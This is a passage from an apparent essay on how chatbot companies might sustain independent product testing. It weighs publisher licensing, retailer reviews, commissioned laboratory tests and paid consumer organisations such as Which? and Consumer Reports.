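Chatbot companies could pay the publishers whose work they use. Besides its agreement with Reddit, OpenAI has one with Axel Springer that lets ChatGPT use Business Insider and Politico, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Licensing could support independent tests if the money reached the publishers that run them and covered the income they lose from fewer visits. The site in the example would need £2,560 a year to make up its shortfall.

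Judging by its financial accounts, Reddit still earns little from licences. Its revenue other than advertising was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of the total, and the company doesn't say how much of that came from licences. The money also goes to Reddit rather than to the people who write the posts, so licences may keep the forum open without giving anyone a new reason to post.

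Product feeds solve a different problem. Their information comes from merchants and makers, so they replace only sellers' own claims, not independent tests.

Reviews held by retailers come closer to replacing forums. A retailer knows who bought a vacuum and can ask them about it two years later, which would be a good way to learn how batteries age. But owners rarely measure noise or compare ten machines under the same conditions, so their reviews can't replace laboratory tests. The retailer also wants to sell the product and decides which reviews to share.

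Commissioned testing is the only one of these replies that would directly replace hands-on tests. A chatbot company could pay a laboratory to buy vacuums from ordinary shops, test them all in the same way and publish the results. The company would have a commercial reason to do so, since its advice on new products would improve, but its competitors could use the published results without paying. If it kept the results private, shoppers could not check them. OpenAI and Google also sell adverts to makers and shops, so the laboratory would need to control which products it tested and have the right to publish bad results.

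Members already pay for testing at Which?, CHOICE and Consumer Reports. This income doesn't depend on clicks, but people still have to find these organisations before they can join. Chatbots may do the most harm here by answering people who would otherwise have become members. They could also help if they sent those people to the tests. Reddit's own survey found that about half of American shoppers check AI recommendations on Reddit before they buy. Reddit uses that figure to sell adverts, but if it is roughly right, many shoppers still want to hear from someone who owns the product.
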